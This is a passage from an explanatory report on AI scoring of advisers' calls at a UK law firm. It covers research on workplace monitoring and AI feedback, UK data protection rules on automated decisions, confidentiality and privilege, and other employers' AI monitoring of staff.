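| In laboratories | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Monitoring system gave feedback | −0.31 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| No feedback | −0.10 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Workers had performance targets | −0.25 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| No targets | −0.08 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

The rows on feedback are the most relevant to call scoring, and the most surprising, because feedback is supposed to help people. Where the system gave feedback, a monitored worker had about a 65% chance of being more stressed than an unmonitored one, and a 68% chance of being less satisfied. Perhaps feedback makes people more aware that someone is watching, or much of it was criticism. The small gain in performance could be due to chance.

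Performance targets were linked to lower satisfaction but had no clear link to stress. The researchers found too few studies to tell whether monitoring does less harm to satisfaction or causes less stress when staff believe it is for their own development. Two samples covered performance, and together they showed no effect from this belief.

None of this proves that monitoring caused the stress. Most of the workplace studies compared existing groups or asked staff about monitoring and stress in a survey. Employers who monitor closely may also pay badly or understaff their teams, and unhappy workers may notice monitoring more. Laboratory experiments avoid these problems but are less like real work. In one, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, which can't reveal much about months of marked phone calls. The research is also fairly old, with half of the studies dating from 2009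 or earlier. However, much of the workplace research took place in call centres, so it is closer to the Co-op's situation than a general review of office monitoring would be.

Some evidence also suggests that frequent assessment helps. Bhave (2014), in *The Invisible Eye?*, followed employees over time and found that call quality was better when assessments were closer together. A second study covered two more call centres. The finding that shorter gaps help fits the idea that people improve faster when they hear about a mistake soon after making it. However, firms usually measure call quality with a scorecard, and staff who are assessed more often get more practice at meeting it. A better score may mean that clients are getting better advice, or only that the adviser has learned which sentences earn points.

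### Algorithms, people and the purpose of monitoring

The studies in the meta-analysis mostly compared monitoring with no monitoring. The Co-op already had people listening to some calls, so it matters whether staff react differently when software judges their calls. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) describes four experiments on this.

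The researchers first asked 107 people to recall one occasion when a person had monitored and evaluated them and another when AI had. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their autonomy at 2.8 on average under AI and 3.3 under a person. They also reported a stronger wish to resist the AI, for instance by criticising it or trying to game it.

Memories of this kind may differ in many ways besides who was watching, so the next two experiments controlled the situation. Students met on Zoom and thought up ideas for a theme park. The researchers told some of them that a research assistant was monitoring the session and others that AI was. The "AI" was just a Zoom account named "AI Technology Feed". After three minutes, every group received a message that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Each student then worked alone for five minutes.

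In the first version, with 157 students, those who believed AI was monitoring them averaged 6.1 ideas, against 8.4 for the others. When the researchers invited comments on the study, 31% of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with 7% of the other group. But the assistant had spoken to the students and then left, while the AI account stayed in the meeting and sent written messages. The researchers repeated the study with 117 new students and made the two conditions match. The differences were smaller, with the AI group averaging 6.2 ideas against 7.7 for the other group, and 12% criticising the monitoring against none.

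Because the AI was fake, the difference came from what the students believed about AI, not from the quality of its judgments. Schlund and Zitek suggest that people expect an algorithm to miss context, so they feel they have to behave in a narrower range of ways. Their data supported only part of this account. Lower autonomy helped explain the complaints but not the drop in ideas, which may have another cause, such as distraction.

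Their last experiment is the closest to call scoring, although it was only a survey. The researchers asked 814 people to imagine selling products by phone for a company that analysed a sample of their calls. They varied whether an algorithm or a person did the analysis. They also varied its purpose, which was either to evaluate performance or to give developmental feedback, in other words coaching. The scales again ran from 1 to 7:

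| Purpose | Who analysed the calls | Autonomy | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Algorithm | 2.49 | 5.20 |
| Evaluation | Person | 2.85 | 4.92 |
| Coaching | Algorithm | 3.18 | 4.34 |
| Coaching | Person | 3.03 | 4.55 |

People felt least autonomous when an algorithm evaluated them. When the purpose was coaching, the differences between algorithm and person were small and could easily have been due to chance. The purpose mattered more than whether an algorithm or a person did the analysis. Using an algorithm to coach people rather than evaluate them lowered their intention to quit by 0.86 points, about three times as much as having a person do the evaluation instead.

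The participants only imagined the job for a few minutes, and people who say they would quit often stay. They also had no reason to doubt the stated purpose of the monitoring, whereas real employees can check it against what happens in their appraisals.

*Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) found in five experiments that people accepted behaviour tracking more readily when technology alone carried it out than when humans did. They worried less about negative judgment and felt more autonomous. This probably differs from the earlier results because people accept a machine more easily as a private tool than as a boss. A smartwatch that shows only its wearer that she walked too little is giving her information. If it sends that data to her insurer, which then raises her premium, she has to worry about exercise it failed to count, such as a bike ride.

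Call scoring that sends results to managers loses the advantage that Raveendhran and Fast found, because a human sees the results. The adviser may then have the drawbacks of both kinds of monitoring, since software that she thinks can't understand the circumstances scores her calls, and a manager may judge her on those scores.

### A field experiment with AI coaching

*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) provides unusually good evidence on whether AI feedback helps people do a real job. A large financial company in Asia randomly divided 265 new call centre employees into four groups for a month. Their job was to phone borrowers who were more than 15 days late with a payment and persuade them to pay.

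Each employee made 100 calls a day. Either an AI system or an experienced manager checked five of them, and the next day the employee received an email that contained transcripts of those calls, highlighted mistakes and suggested better wording. The mistakes included vague information, poor persuasion and insults. The AI system, which predated today's language models, transcribed the calls, compared what employees had said with a bank of good practice and retrieved recommendations.

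The company also varied what it told employees about the source of their feedback. Half of those who received AI feedback believed that a manager had written it, and half of those who received a manager's feedback believed that it came from AI. This made it possible to separate the effect of the feedback itself from the effect of believing that AI had produced it.

| Who produced the feedback | Who employees thought produced it | Average collected per day (local currency) | Mistakes corrected by week four |
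|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 11,212 | 14.1 |
| AI | Manager | 11,882 | 18.4 |
| Manager | AI | 9,994 | 5.3 |
| Manager | Manager | 10,489 | 6.3 |

Overall, employees who received feedback from AI collected 12.9% more than those who received it from managers. Employees who believed their feedback came from AI collected 5.4% less than those who believed it came from a manager, whatever the true source. They also trusted the feedback less and worried more about losing their jobs to a machine.

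Comparing the first and last rows of the table shows the effect of AI feedback when the employer is honest with staff about its source. AI feedback still raised collections by about 7%, or roughly $100 per employee per day, but the gain was about half as large as when staff didn't know the true source.

Tong and colleagues found that the AI identified about 24 mistakes per email, while managers identified 11, and that it made more suggestions for fixing each one. Employees who heard about more mistakes had more to correct, which accounts for part of the AI feedback's advantage in the last column. Each manager also had to review about 110 calls a day, slightly more than an employee made, and write feedback on them. Managers might have done much better with half an hour for each call, but most firms can't afford that, so the comparison is a fair test of the options employers really have.

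Performance appeared to drop only among the newest staff when employees learned that their feedback came from AI. Those who had been there for four months or more showed no clear drop. The subgroups were small and nobody in the experiment had been at the company for more than seven months, so the result is weak evidence of how disclosure would affect an adviser with ten years' experience.

The experiment tested AI call scoring only as a way to train employees. They received the results as training, and the human resources department, not the managers who gave feedback, decided on promotions and dismissals. All four groups had the same number of calls checked, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of being monitored more. In a pilot, the system had wrongly identified mistakes less than 1% of the time, whereas the language models in Dialpad's tests disagreed with the reference answers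 on about one question in eight.

The researchers measured success by money collected, and they limit their conclusions to structured tasks with a clear goal and agreed examples of good and bad scripts. Parts of a probate enquiry fit that description, such as checking the caller's identity and explaining the fee, but working out whether a bereaved caller needs to pay for anything does not.

### The ILO's warning

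In April 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, published a working paper on psychosocial risks by Karimova (2026), *AI Systems at Work*. These risks are features of how employers design and manage work that can damage health, such as excessive workload or lack of control. According to HCAMag's *AI adoption raises psychosocial risks at work, ILO warns*, the paper lists among them "intrusive surveillance, loss of job autonomy and workplace dignity", along with excessive data collection and a lack of transparency. It also links automated management to more intense work and cognitive overload.

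In its coverage of the paper, the human resources outlet People Matters recommends that employers state what data they collect and who can see it. It also suggests that they consider explaining AI decisions to staff and letting them have a person review those decisions.

The warning identifies ways AI could harm workers but doesn't measure how often it does. UN News' *Long hours, stress and harassment are causing hundreds of thousands of early deaths* (2026), from the same month, covers a separate ILO report that links more than 840,000 deaths a year to psychosocial risks at work. That total includes deaths linked to long hours, job insecurity and bullying, and is not an estimate of deaths from monitoring.

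### Predictions for a firm that scores every call

A firm that goes from checking a few calls to scoring all of them changes both the amount of monitoring and who does it. Neither Tong and colleagues nor Schlund and Zitek varied the amount, and the meta-analysis mostly compared some monitoring with none, so anyone forecasting the effect of such a change has to combine these results.

Monitoring probably raises stress modestly on average, with wide differences between firms. The correlation of 0.27 for systems that give feedback suggests that the rise could be larger. That figure may overstate the effect at a firm that already listened to some calls, because its staff are used to being monitored. However, assessing every call could raise stress more than the monitoring in past studies did.

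Reviewing every call would have some benefit for advisers, though, because their results would no longer depend on which calls a reviewer happened to pick. The model's errors would still affect those results. These studies can't show whether staff would value the benefit more than they would mind the extra monitoring.

Staff will probably get better at whatever the scorecard measures, especially if they receive specific comments soon after a call. Clients are much less certain to benefit. Fernie and Metcalf, discussing pay, explained that if an employer rewards the parts of a job that are easy to measure, employees will neglect the rest. Awarding a point for offering appointments, as the invented scorecard does, would encourage this neglect.

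The most direct evidence is about the purpose of the scores. Coaching and evaluation can use the same model, scorecard and recordings, but in coaching the adviser uses the results to improve, while in evaluation someone else uses them to decide how good she is. Calling a system coaching probably won't help for long if low scores lead to warnings or smaller bonuses. Targets deserve particular caution because they are linked with lower job satisfaction, and giving every call a percentage makes them very easy to set.

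Who controls the results could matter too. A firm might send routine marks only to the adviser, and pass a call to a manager only when the model flags a serious fault that could have harmed a client. The firm could still find clients who received bad advice, without giving managers a running score on each adviser. The experiments by Raveendhran and Fast suggest that people would accept this arrangement more readily. However, a manager would take longer to notice an adviser who was ignoring their marks.

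The evidence for a right to contest scores is indirect, since none of these experiments let people appeal. But such a right would address one of people's main objections to algorithmic judgment, that it ignores the circumstances. Van Zoonen and von Bonsdorff (2025) surveyed European crowdworkers, who do paid tasks through online platforms, three times. Algorithmic surveillance undermined their trust and sense of fairness, especially when the data lacked context. If an adviser can tell someone with the authority to change her score why she skipped a question, she can supply that context and help the firm find scoring errors. An appeal that sends the same transcript back to the same model would not supply context or find errors well.

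## The rules that applied when the system arrived in summer 2026

No UK law dealt specifically with call scoring in summer 2026. An employer scoring calls had to follow general data protection, employment and equality law, and a law firm also had to follow the SRA's rules. Data protection law covered monitoring in the most detail. Its main text is the UK GDPR, which the UK adapted from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation after Brexit. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforced it until 30 September 2026. The Information Commission, which still uses the initials ICO, then took over with the same role and powers, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

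### Lawful basis, necessity and transparency

An employer needs a legal ground, called a lawful basis, for using personal data. Consent rarely works for monitoring, because an adviser who depends on the job can't easily refuse. The most likely basis for call scoring is "legitimate interests". To rely on it, the employer must have a genuine purpose, the monitoring must be necessary for that purpose, and the interests of staff must not outweigh it.

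How much monitoring is necessary depends on its purpose. A firm that wants to find the clients who received bad advice has a good argument for checking every call, since a reviewer who hears ten calls a month will miss most of those clients. Coaching requires checking far fewer calls. In the experiment by Tong and colleagues, debt collectors improved with feedback on five of their 100 daily calls. A firm that only wants to know whether its service is getting better could use figures for the whole team. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation paper on workplace monitoring, makes the same point about productivity trends, for which aggregated or anonymised data would probably be enough. So even if a firm can justify scoring every call, it might not be able to justify showing managers a running percentage for each adviser.

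The paper also summarises employers' existing duties to limit the data they collect, keep it accurate and secure, and use it only for its original purpose. For example, a firm that introduces scores to check compliance can't simply start using them to set sales targets.

Employers must also tell staff clearly how staff data is used. An adviser whose calls are scored would learn much more from the scorecard, the weight of each point and a list of who sees the results than from a privacy notice that mentions "quality monitoring". The law doesn't specify that level of detail. The ICO's *Employment practices and data protection* uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for what the regulator expects employers to do unless they can show that another approach complies. Much of the advice on good monitoring uses "should".

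Before high-risk monitoring starts, the employer must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the privacy risks. The UK government gives profiling and continuous monitoring as examples of activities that require one. Call scoring is very likely to count as both, because the UK GDPR's definition of profiling includes automated analysis of a person's performance at work, and the scoring runs on every call.

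In the assessment, the employer describes the processing, tests whether it is necessary and proportionate, identifies risks and sets out how it will reduce them. A useful assessment of call scoring would report how often the model is wrong, and whether it is wrong more often for some accents. Where appropriate, the employer must also seek the views of staff or their representatives. If a high risk remains that the employer can't reduce, it must consult the ICO before going ahead. The employer doesn't have to publish the assessment, so advisers may never learn the findings.

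According to Out-Law's *‘Consult first’ duty considered for use of employee monitoring tech*, Stephanie Lees, a data protection specialist at the law firm Pinsent Masons, thinks most employers that introduce monitoring will already be carrying out such an assessment. This is her impression rather than a survey finding, and her clients are probably more careful than most employers.

Employment and equality law govern how the employer uses the results. Disciplinary action has to be fair, and the employer remains responsible if an automated system puts people with a protected characteristic at a disadvantage. A regional accent isn't protected in itself, but national origin is, so a scoring system that worked badly for Scottish speakers could lead to a discrimination claim. Employers must also assess health and safety risks, including stress.

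### When a score becomes a decision

Stricter rules apply when a computer makes an important decision about someone with no real human input. The old Article 22 of the UK GDPR allowed such decisions only if they were necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, by the law firm Kennedys, explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles were in force by summer 2026. The section of the Act that replaced Article 22 also amended the matching rules for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), and those changes took full effect on 5 February 2026.

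The Act relaxed the law, and employers can now let software make most decisions about staff if they give staff a way to object. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, quotes the ICO as describing this as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

Article 22A defines the decisions in question, which must be both significant and solely automated. A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, and solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Article 22B restricts such decisions when they are based on sensitive data, Article 22C sets out the safeguards, and Article 22D lets ministers refine the rules through regulations.

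The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) interprets these terms (ADM stands for automated decision-making). The regulator treats a decision as a conclusion, reached after some analysis, that may influence what happens next or engage a person's rights. Applying a simple rule that a human has already set, such as refusing a type of payment card, doesn't count. Effects on pay, promotion or professional reputation can make a decision significant.

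For human involvement to be meaningful, the ICO expects the person to:

- assess the decision at a point when doing so can change the outcome;
- have the authority and discretion to alter it;
- understand how the system works and where it goes wrong;
- consider the relevant data and factors behind the result.

This applies to every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions still have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement either, because the designer takes no part in assessing a particular person. The employer should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

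It is unclear whether a score can itself be a decision before any manager acts on it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision where a lender drew heavily on it. UK courts don't have to follow that ruling but may take it into account. The ICO's list of significant effects also includes scoring systems that influence someone's professional standing, which would help an adviser argue that a score is a decision. But in one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO treats the warning as the decision, and on that approach a call score is only evidence until someone uses it.

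### A bonus that nobody reviewed

Suppose a firm pays advisers a £300 bonus each quarter if their calls average at least 85%, and its policy is that managers make all decisions about bonuses. The adviser from the earlier example deserves 90% but averages 82% because the speech software transcribes her accent poorly. The dashboard puts her on a list of 12 people who will not receive a bonus. Her manager opens the list and clicks "approve" without checking further.

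The 82% came from the model's evaluation of her work, so the firm couldn't successfully argue that the software only applied a human rule, the 85% threshold. Losing £300 affects her finances, and the ICO treats an algorithm's setting of a factory worker's pay as a significant decision. The manager had the authority to change the result but didn't look at anything that could have led him to do so. The decision was therefore solely automated in substance, despite his click and the written policy.

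The UK government says that algorithmic management, in which software supports or replaces what managers do, can start by informing human decisions and become solely automated decision-making if the human oversight is only token.

The manager can do a real review without listening to hundreds of calls. The model marks 90% of the points on her calls correctly. On average, a call has 45 points she should pass and 5 she should fail. The model wrongly fails 4.5 of the 45 and correctly fails 4.5 of the 5, so half the fails against her are mistakes. If the manager checks ten randomly chosen fails against the recordings, and the errors are independent, the chance that he finds no mistakes is less than one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰). The check might take him a few minutes, or several hours if the fails are for omissions.

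The manager has to carry out this review for all 12 people on the list before the firm withholds their bonuses. Reviewing only two of them would be a spot check. He could listen to a sample of each person's calls, because he would still be considering every decision, though the ICO doesn't specify how large the sample should be. After a proper review, the manager could still withhold the bonus, and the safeguards for solely automated decisions would not apply.

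If nobody carries out such a review, Article 22C requires the firm to give the adviser information about the decision, let her put her side, let her obtain human intervention and let her contest the result. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains that the firm should tell her which factors contributed to her particular outcome, so a general description of the scoring system isn't enough. A list of the points she failed, with the passages quoted as evidence, would do much to meet this requirement. The firm must act on her challenge within a month, or three if it is complex. The person who reviews it needs access to the original data and must consider any new evidence the adviser provides.

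The ICO calls this later review human "intervention", to distinguish it from human "involvement" before the decision. If a manager reviewed an adviser's calls before the decision, even badly, she has no right under Article 22C to a second review. She can still ask for a copy of her data, have inaccurate data corrected, object to the monitoring or bring a grievance, but none of these is as direct as a right to contest the decision.

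Article 22B may also matter more on probate calls than on others. It generally bars solely automated decisions based even partly on "special category" data, such as information about health or religion, unless the person explicitly consents or the decision meets other narrow conditions. Bereaved callers often talk about illness. If the transcripts used to score an adviser include such details, the adviser could argue that the article bars the firm from fully automating the decision. The counter-argument is that the score measures the adviser's conduct, not anyone's health. No UK court appears to have settled the point.

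### How employers apply the human review test

An ICO report on recruitment, published in March 2026 and summarised by Inside Privacy, found that many employers described their tools as decision support when people often had no meaningful involvement in the decisions. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers, who took part voluntarily and so were probably not the worst offenders. Hiring also differs from managing existing staff, because a manager who works with an adviser every day knows more about her than a recruiter knows about an applicant. Still, the Co-op's statement that its system makes no decisions doesn't settle the legal position, which depends on how its managers use the scores.

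Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) covered earlier advice that reviewers must not "routinely" apply what a system recommends. The ICO's advice on monitoring staff, *What do we need to do if we use monitoring tools*, adds that reviewers should weigh up the recommendation and consider other factors. In its example, a courier firm's HR manager checks customer complaints against tracking data and talks to the driver before issuing a warning.

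A firm that introduced call scoring in August 2026 had no final, up-to-date guidance on the new articles. The monitoring guidance still described the old Article 22. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) shows that the detailed advice on meaningful involvement came from a draft dated 31 March 2026, although the government's consultation paper called it "published". The ICO took comments until 29 May, and its list of guidance in preparation, *Technology*, gave "Winter 2026" for the final version. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanied the draft, noted that organisations were inconsistent about human involvement.

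Regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026) expected the code before the end of the year. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described both the code and the regulator's work on automated decisions as forthcoming. The draft was therefore the best indication of how the ICO would read the law, but the final version could differ.

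### The government's consultation on monitoring

The government was considering further rules at the time. From 8 July to 30 September 2026, the Department for Business and Trade consulted on what it calls workplace monitoring technologies, meaning digital tools that collect, analyse or act on data about workers. These tools include call scoring. The proposals cover England, Wales and Scotland, but not Northern Ireland.

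The department admitted it didn't know how common monitoring was. Estimates since the pandemic ranged from 20% to 85%, probably because surveys defined it differently. In a 2025 survey of managers, one in three organisations monitored employees' digital activity. The figure in ICO research from 2023 was one in five employers, but the two surveys may not be comparable.

The consultation paper sets out eight principles for employers:

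| Principle | What employers should do |
|---|---|
| Purpose and rationale | Explain which problem the monitoring addresses and how |
| Transparency and understanding | Tell workers in plain terms what data they collect and which decisions it affects |
| Worker engagement and voice | Involve workers or their representatives when introducing the technology or relying on it for significant decisions |
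| Fairness and equality | Check for biased or incomplete data and unfair outcomes |
| Necessity, proportionality and privacy | Consider less intrusive methods and resist gradual expansion |
| Human oversight and accountability | Have people who understand the system review its results, and let workers challenge decisions |
| Dignity and wellbeing | Monitor and reduce harm to mental health |
| Accuracy, reliability and review | Check regularly that the system works and is still needed |

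Most of these restate existing law. Lees told Out-Law that they "map closely" onto the UK GDPR. The main addition is an emphasis on involving workers early, for example by testing a system with a group of them and adjusting its thresholds in response to their views. A trial of call scoring could show that a scorecard penalises honest advice before the scores affect anyone's pay.

The government asked for views on three ways of putting the principles into practice, and stressed that it had not chosen between them.

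Option A is a statutory code of practice with supporting guidance. A worker could not sue over a breach of the code alone. The code would help her only if she won a related claim, such as one for unfair dismissal or discrimination, and the tribunal found that her employer had unreasonably ignored it. The tribunal could then raise her compensation by up to 25%. In 2026 most employees needed two years' service to claim unfair dismissal, so a new adviser dismissed over her scores would usually have had to show discrimination or some other special ground.

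Option B would create a legal duty to consult and negotiate with a trade union or, where there is none, elected staff representatives. The employer would have to start early enough for workers to influence the outcome and aim for an agreement, but it could go ahead without one. If the employer skipped the process, workers could go to an employment tribunal, which might award compensation without stopping the monitoring. The government also described a lighter version, in which employers would only have to provide information, invite comments and record how they had considered them.

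Option C is guidance with no legal force. It would be the quickest to produce and update, and could include examples for particular settings such as call centres. But the government acknowledges that the employers who most need to change are the least likely to follow it.

The paper also states that no intervention "remains a legitimate outcome" if the evidence doesn't show a clear problem.

A duty to consult would be the strongest option, but it is hard to decide when it should apply. Employers often introduce monitoring in stages. A firm might record calls for years, then add transcripts, then have a model score a few calls, and finally score them all. It might later replace the model or start using the scores for bonuses. Consulting at every stage would exhaust everyone, but consulting only when recording began would miss the changes that matter most to staff. The government's questions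 suggest a sensible solution, which is that a change in a system's purpose, or in how an employer uses the results, could trigger the duty. Employers would then have to consult on linking scores to pay but not on routine software updates.

Trade unions want the duty. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of UK unions, pointed out in *Make Work Pay* that Labour had promised consultation and negotiation over surveillance technology "at a minimum". Only option B would keep that promise in full. The TUC also cited a 2020 survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect, in which more than 70% had no confidence in how employers involved them in decisions about technology. The Communication Workers Union, which represents staff in telecoms, financial services and other industries, argued that monitoring increases stress and sickness absence and so costs employers money (CWU, 2026). The meta-analysis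 by Siegel and colleagues supports the claim about stress, but found only a small average effect.

From the employers' side, Lees warned that consulting works councils (elected staff bodies in some EU countries) can be slow, and that international companies already face a patchwork of rules.

Hodge (2026), in *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools*, reported on 3 December that the government was still considering the options, so none of them applied when the Co-op's system arrived that summer. UK employers had to consult staff about new monitoring only in limited circumstances, for example where it affected health and safety or where an existing agreement required it.

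### What callers need to know

The recording of a probate call also contains the caller's information, which is often more sensitive than the adviser's. Regulations from 2018 allow a business to record calls without consent to check compliance or standards of service, as long as it makes all reasonable efforts to inform the people who use its phone system. Under the UK GDPR, callers must also be able to find out who is using their data, why and on what lawful basis, who receives it, how long the firm keeps it and what rights they have.

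A firm can give the essentials in a short announcement and put the rest in a privacy notice, which spares recently bereaved callers from hearing all of it read aloud. The wording "We record calls for training and quality" covers review by a person, but it doesn't indicate that software will transcribe everything the caller says and send it to an outside AI company. The UK GDPR does not specifically require a recorded message to mention AI, but its general requirements of fairness and transparency make it safer to do so. The privacy notice must identify the suppliers that receive the data, or at least the types of supplier.

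Callers also mention their health, and the firm needs an additional legal condition to use that information. One such condition covers legal claims, which the ICO interprets as including legal advice. It is less clear that this condition covers scoring the adviser's performance. The firm could reduce the problem by removing medical details from transcripts before scoring them, though software will miss some.

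### Data about the dead

UK data protection law protects only living people. A dead woman's bank balance is therefore not personal data about her, but it may be personal data about the widower who inherits it. A lawyer's duty of confidentiality works differently, because it survives the client's death and passes to her personal representatives, the people who administer the estate. The two sets of rules overlap in an awkward way:

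| Whose information | Data protection law | Firm's duty of confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| A caller who becomes a client | Applies | Applies |
| A caller who only makes an enquiry | Applies | Usually applies, as a prospective client |
| A dead person who was the firm's client | Doesn't apply | Continues after death |
| A dead person who never was | Doesn't apply | Covers what the caller reveals in confidence |
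| A living relative whom the caller mentions | Applies | Covers what the caller reveals in confidence |

Suppose a man rings to ask what is in his late mother's will, which the firm wrote. The adviser politely and correctly refuses to tell him, because he isn't an executor and the executors control that information. If her scorecard included the question "Did the adviser answer the caller's questions?", she would lose marks for keeping a client's confidence.

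### The SRA's rules on confidentiality and supervision

The SRA's code of conduct for firms requires them to keep the affairs of current and former clients confidential, unless the client consents or the law requires or permits disclosure. It also requires them to have an effective system for supervising clients' matters and makes them accountable for work they carry out through others, including contractors.

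These rules give a law firm a good reason to check calls, but they don't prescribe a method. A firm can supervise its advisers by listening to a sample of calls, sitting beside them or reviewing their files. The Co-op says its system meets the SRA's requirements. Even if it does, those requirements didn't oblige the Co-op to score every call. The firm and its managers remain responsible for supervision when they use a model.

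The SRA also requires firms to act in the best interests of each client, and a scorecard that rewards every offer of an appointment can conflict with that duty.

Checking every call also creates a duty that sampling mostly avoided. Under the code, a firm must be open with clients when something goes wrong and put matters right if it can. Once a model flags a call in which an adviser told an executor to pay out money too early, the firm has a warning that it can't reasonably ignore. If it uses the flags to coach its advisers but never contacts the affected clients, it will find that hard to defend. At the error rates discussed earlier, most flags will be false, so somebody has to check the recordings before the firm alarms a grieving family.

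### Legal privilege on a first enquiry

Legal privilege protects a client more strongly than confidentiality does. It lets her refuse to disclose communications with her lawyer, even to a court, if they were confidential and their main purpose was to get or give legal advice.

A caller doesn't have to sign anything before privilege can apply. The House of Lords accepted in *Minter v Priest* (1930) that privilege can protect a conversation with a solicitor whom someone is only thinking of hiring, even if the solicitor then turns the work down. It didn't protect the conversation in that case, which had strayed beyond legal advice. Privilege exists for calls like one in which a widower explains how he and his wife owned their house and asks whether he needs a grant of probate, but probably not for a call that covers only prices and opening hours.

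Many people who answer such calls aren't lawyers. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, communications with a member of staff at an alternative business structure can be privileged if she is a lawyer or acts under the direction and supervision of one, but only to the extent that they would have been if the supervising lawyer had provided the service. If a non-lawyer gives legal advice with no lawyer directing her, the family could have to disclose the conversation in a later dispute over the will.

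### Sending client information to an AI supplier

An outside company that scores calls on a firm's instructions is a "processor" in data protection law, and the firm remains responsible for the data. The two companies need a written contract that requires the supplier to act only on the firm's instructions, keep the data secure and confidential, help the firm respond to people who exercise their rights, submit to audits, and delete or return the data when the work ends. The supplier needs the firm's permission to bring in other companies. Call scoring may involve several, for example if the software company sends transcripts to OpenAI, which stores them with a cloud provider. If any of them handles the data outside the UK, the firm also needs a lawful arrangement for the transfer.

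The firm should settle whether the supplier may use transcripts to improve its own products. A supplier that does so is using them for its own purposes and is no longer just a processor. A law firm probably could not allow this without its clients' consent, because the duty of confidentiality has no exception for product development.

In its *AdTech 3.0* report on online advertising, the ICO wrote that organisations need evidence of what their suppliers do with data and shouldn't rely only on contractual assurances. The same reasoning applies to call scoring. In October 2026, the ICO also warned that companies remain responsible for personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*).

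The SRA took a similar approach to confidentiality in May 2025, when it authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help people recover small debts. It first sought reassurance that the firm would check the quality of its work and keep client information confidential. So the regulator doesn't object in principle to AI that handles clients' affairs.

UK court rulings on lawyers' use of AI have mostly concerned citations of cases that a chatbot invented. In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court told the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent this. In an immigration case published in 2026, the Upper Tribunal also warned that putting client documents into an open AI tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain, which breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. It distinguished open tools from closed ones, which don't make the information public.

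The warning is too broad as a description of the technology. Typing a letter into a chatbot doesn't publish it, although the company may keep the text and train on it. The distinction between open and closed tools is still useful. A business service bound by contract to keep transcripts confidential is much closer to what the tribunal calls a closed tool, even if its model comes from the company that makes ChatGPT. English courts have also long accepted that a client can share a privileged document in confidence for a limited purpose without losing privilege against everyone else. A firm with a sound contract therefore has a good argument that call scoring leaves its clients' privilege intact. An adviser who pastes a transcript into her personal chatbot account puts that privilege at risk.

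## Other employers' AI monitoring of staff, February to October 2026

In 2026, the fast-food chain Burger King, the technology company Meta and the British training company Multiverse also drew attention for using AI to monitor their staff. Reports on the Co-op mentioned all three, and Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026) described a wider trend. These cases became news because the employers were well known or their staff had complained, so they can't show how common AI monitoring is or how staff usually react to it. But we can compare what the employers recorded, why they recorded it and how they responded to objections.

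### Burger King's headset assistant

On 26 February 2026 Burger King's owner, Restaurant Brands International, said it was testing an AI assistant called Patty in 500 US restaurants. Patty runs on an OpenAI model and talks to staff through their headsets. Much of what it does doesn't involve assessing anyone's work. Fortune (2026) reported that it alerts the manager when the drinks machine is low on Diet Coke or a customer reports a messy bathroom. Staff can ask it how to make a dish, or tell it to remove one from the digital menu when ingredients run out.

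The company was also exploring a use closer to call scoring, as Patty can detect when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share this with managers. According to Deseret News (2026), the system activates when a customer pulls into the drive-through and stops when the interaction ends, so it doesn't listen to everything employees say. This limit protects chat between colleagues during quiet periods, but makes less difference to someone taking orders through a busy lunch, when there is nearly always a customer.

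Reports conflicted on whether Patty scores individual workers. Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI to Make Sure Human Employees Say* reported that it scores them on friendliness based on the phrases they use. Burger King said that it identifies overall service patterns and doesn't evaluate individuals. The Jerusalem Post, citing the BBC, reported that the phrases can contribute to a friendliness rating for a whole restaurant, which the company called a coaching aid. Thibault Roux, Burger King's chief digital officer, told NBC, "It's really a coaching tool", according to *Burger King Tests AI Agent to Coach Workers*, published by NACS, the US trade association for convenience stores.

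The company's account is more specific than the early report and is better evidence of how it meant to use the system. However, a restaurant's rating hides individuals only if it combines several people's work. For example, suppose three employees take equal numbers of orders on separate shifts. If two of them thank 90% of their customers and the other thanks 40%, the restaurant's figure is 73%. A manager who sees only that figure can't tell who is less polite, but one who sees the figure for each shift can work it out from the rota. It is unclear how finely Burger King breaks down its results.

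Coaching is also difficult without information about individuals. A manager who sees only the 73% figure can remind everyone to say thank you, but can't help the one person who needs it. The software could give feedback privately through the headset, one solution that Raveendhran and Fast's experiments support.

Although Patty uses a language model, counting polite words has the same weakness as the older keyword software. Roux described choosing keywords as one step towards defining friendliness. A bad definition would do less damage here than on a probate call, where the wrong advice can cost a family money.

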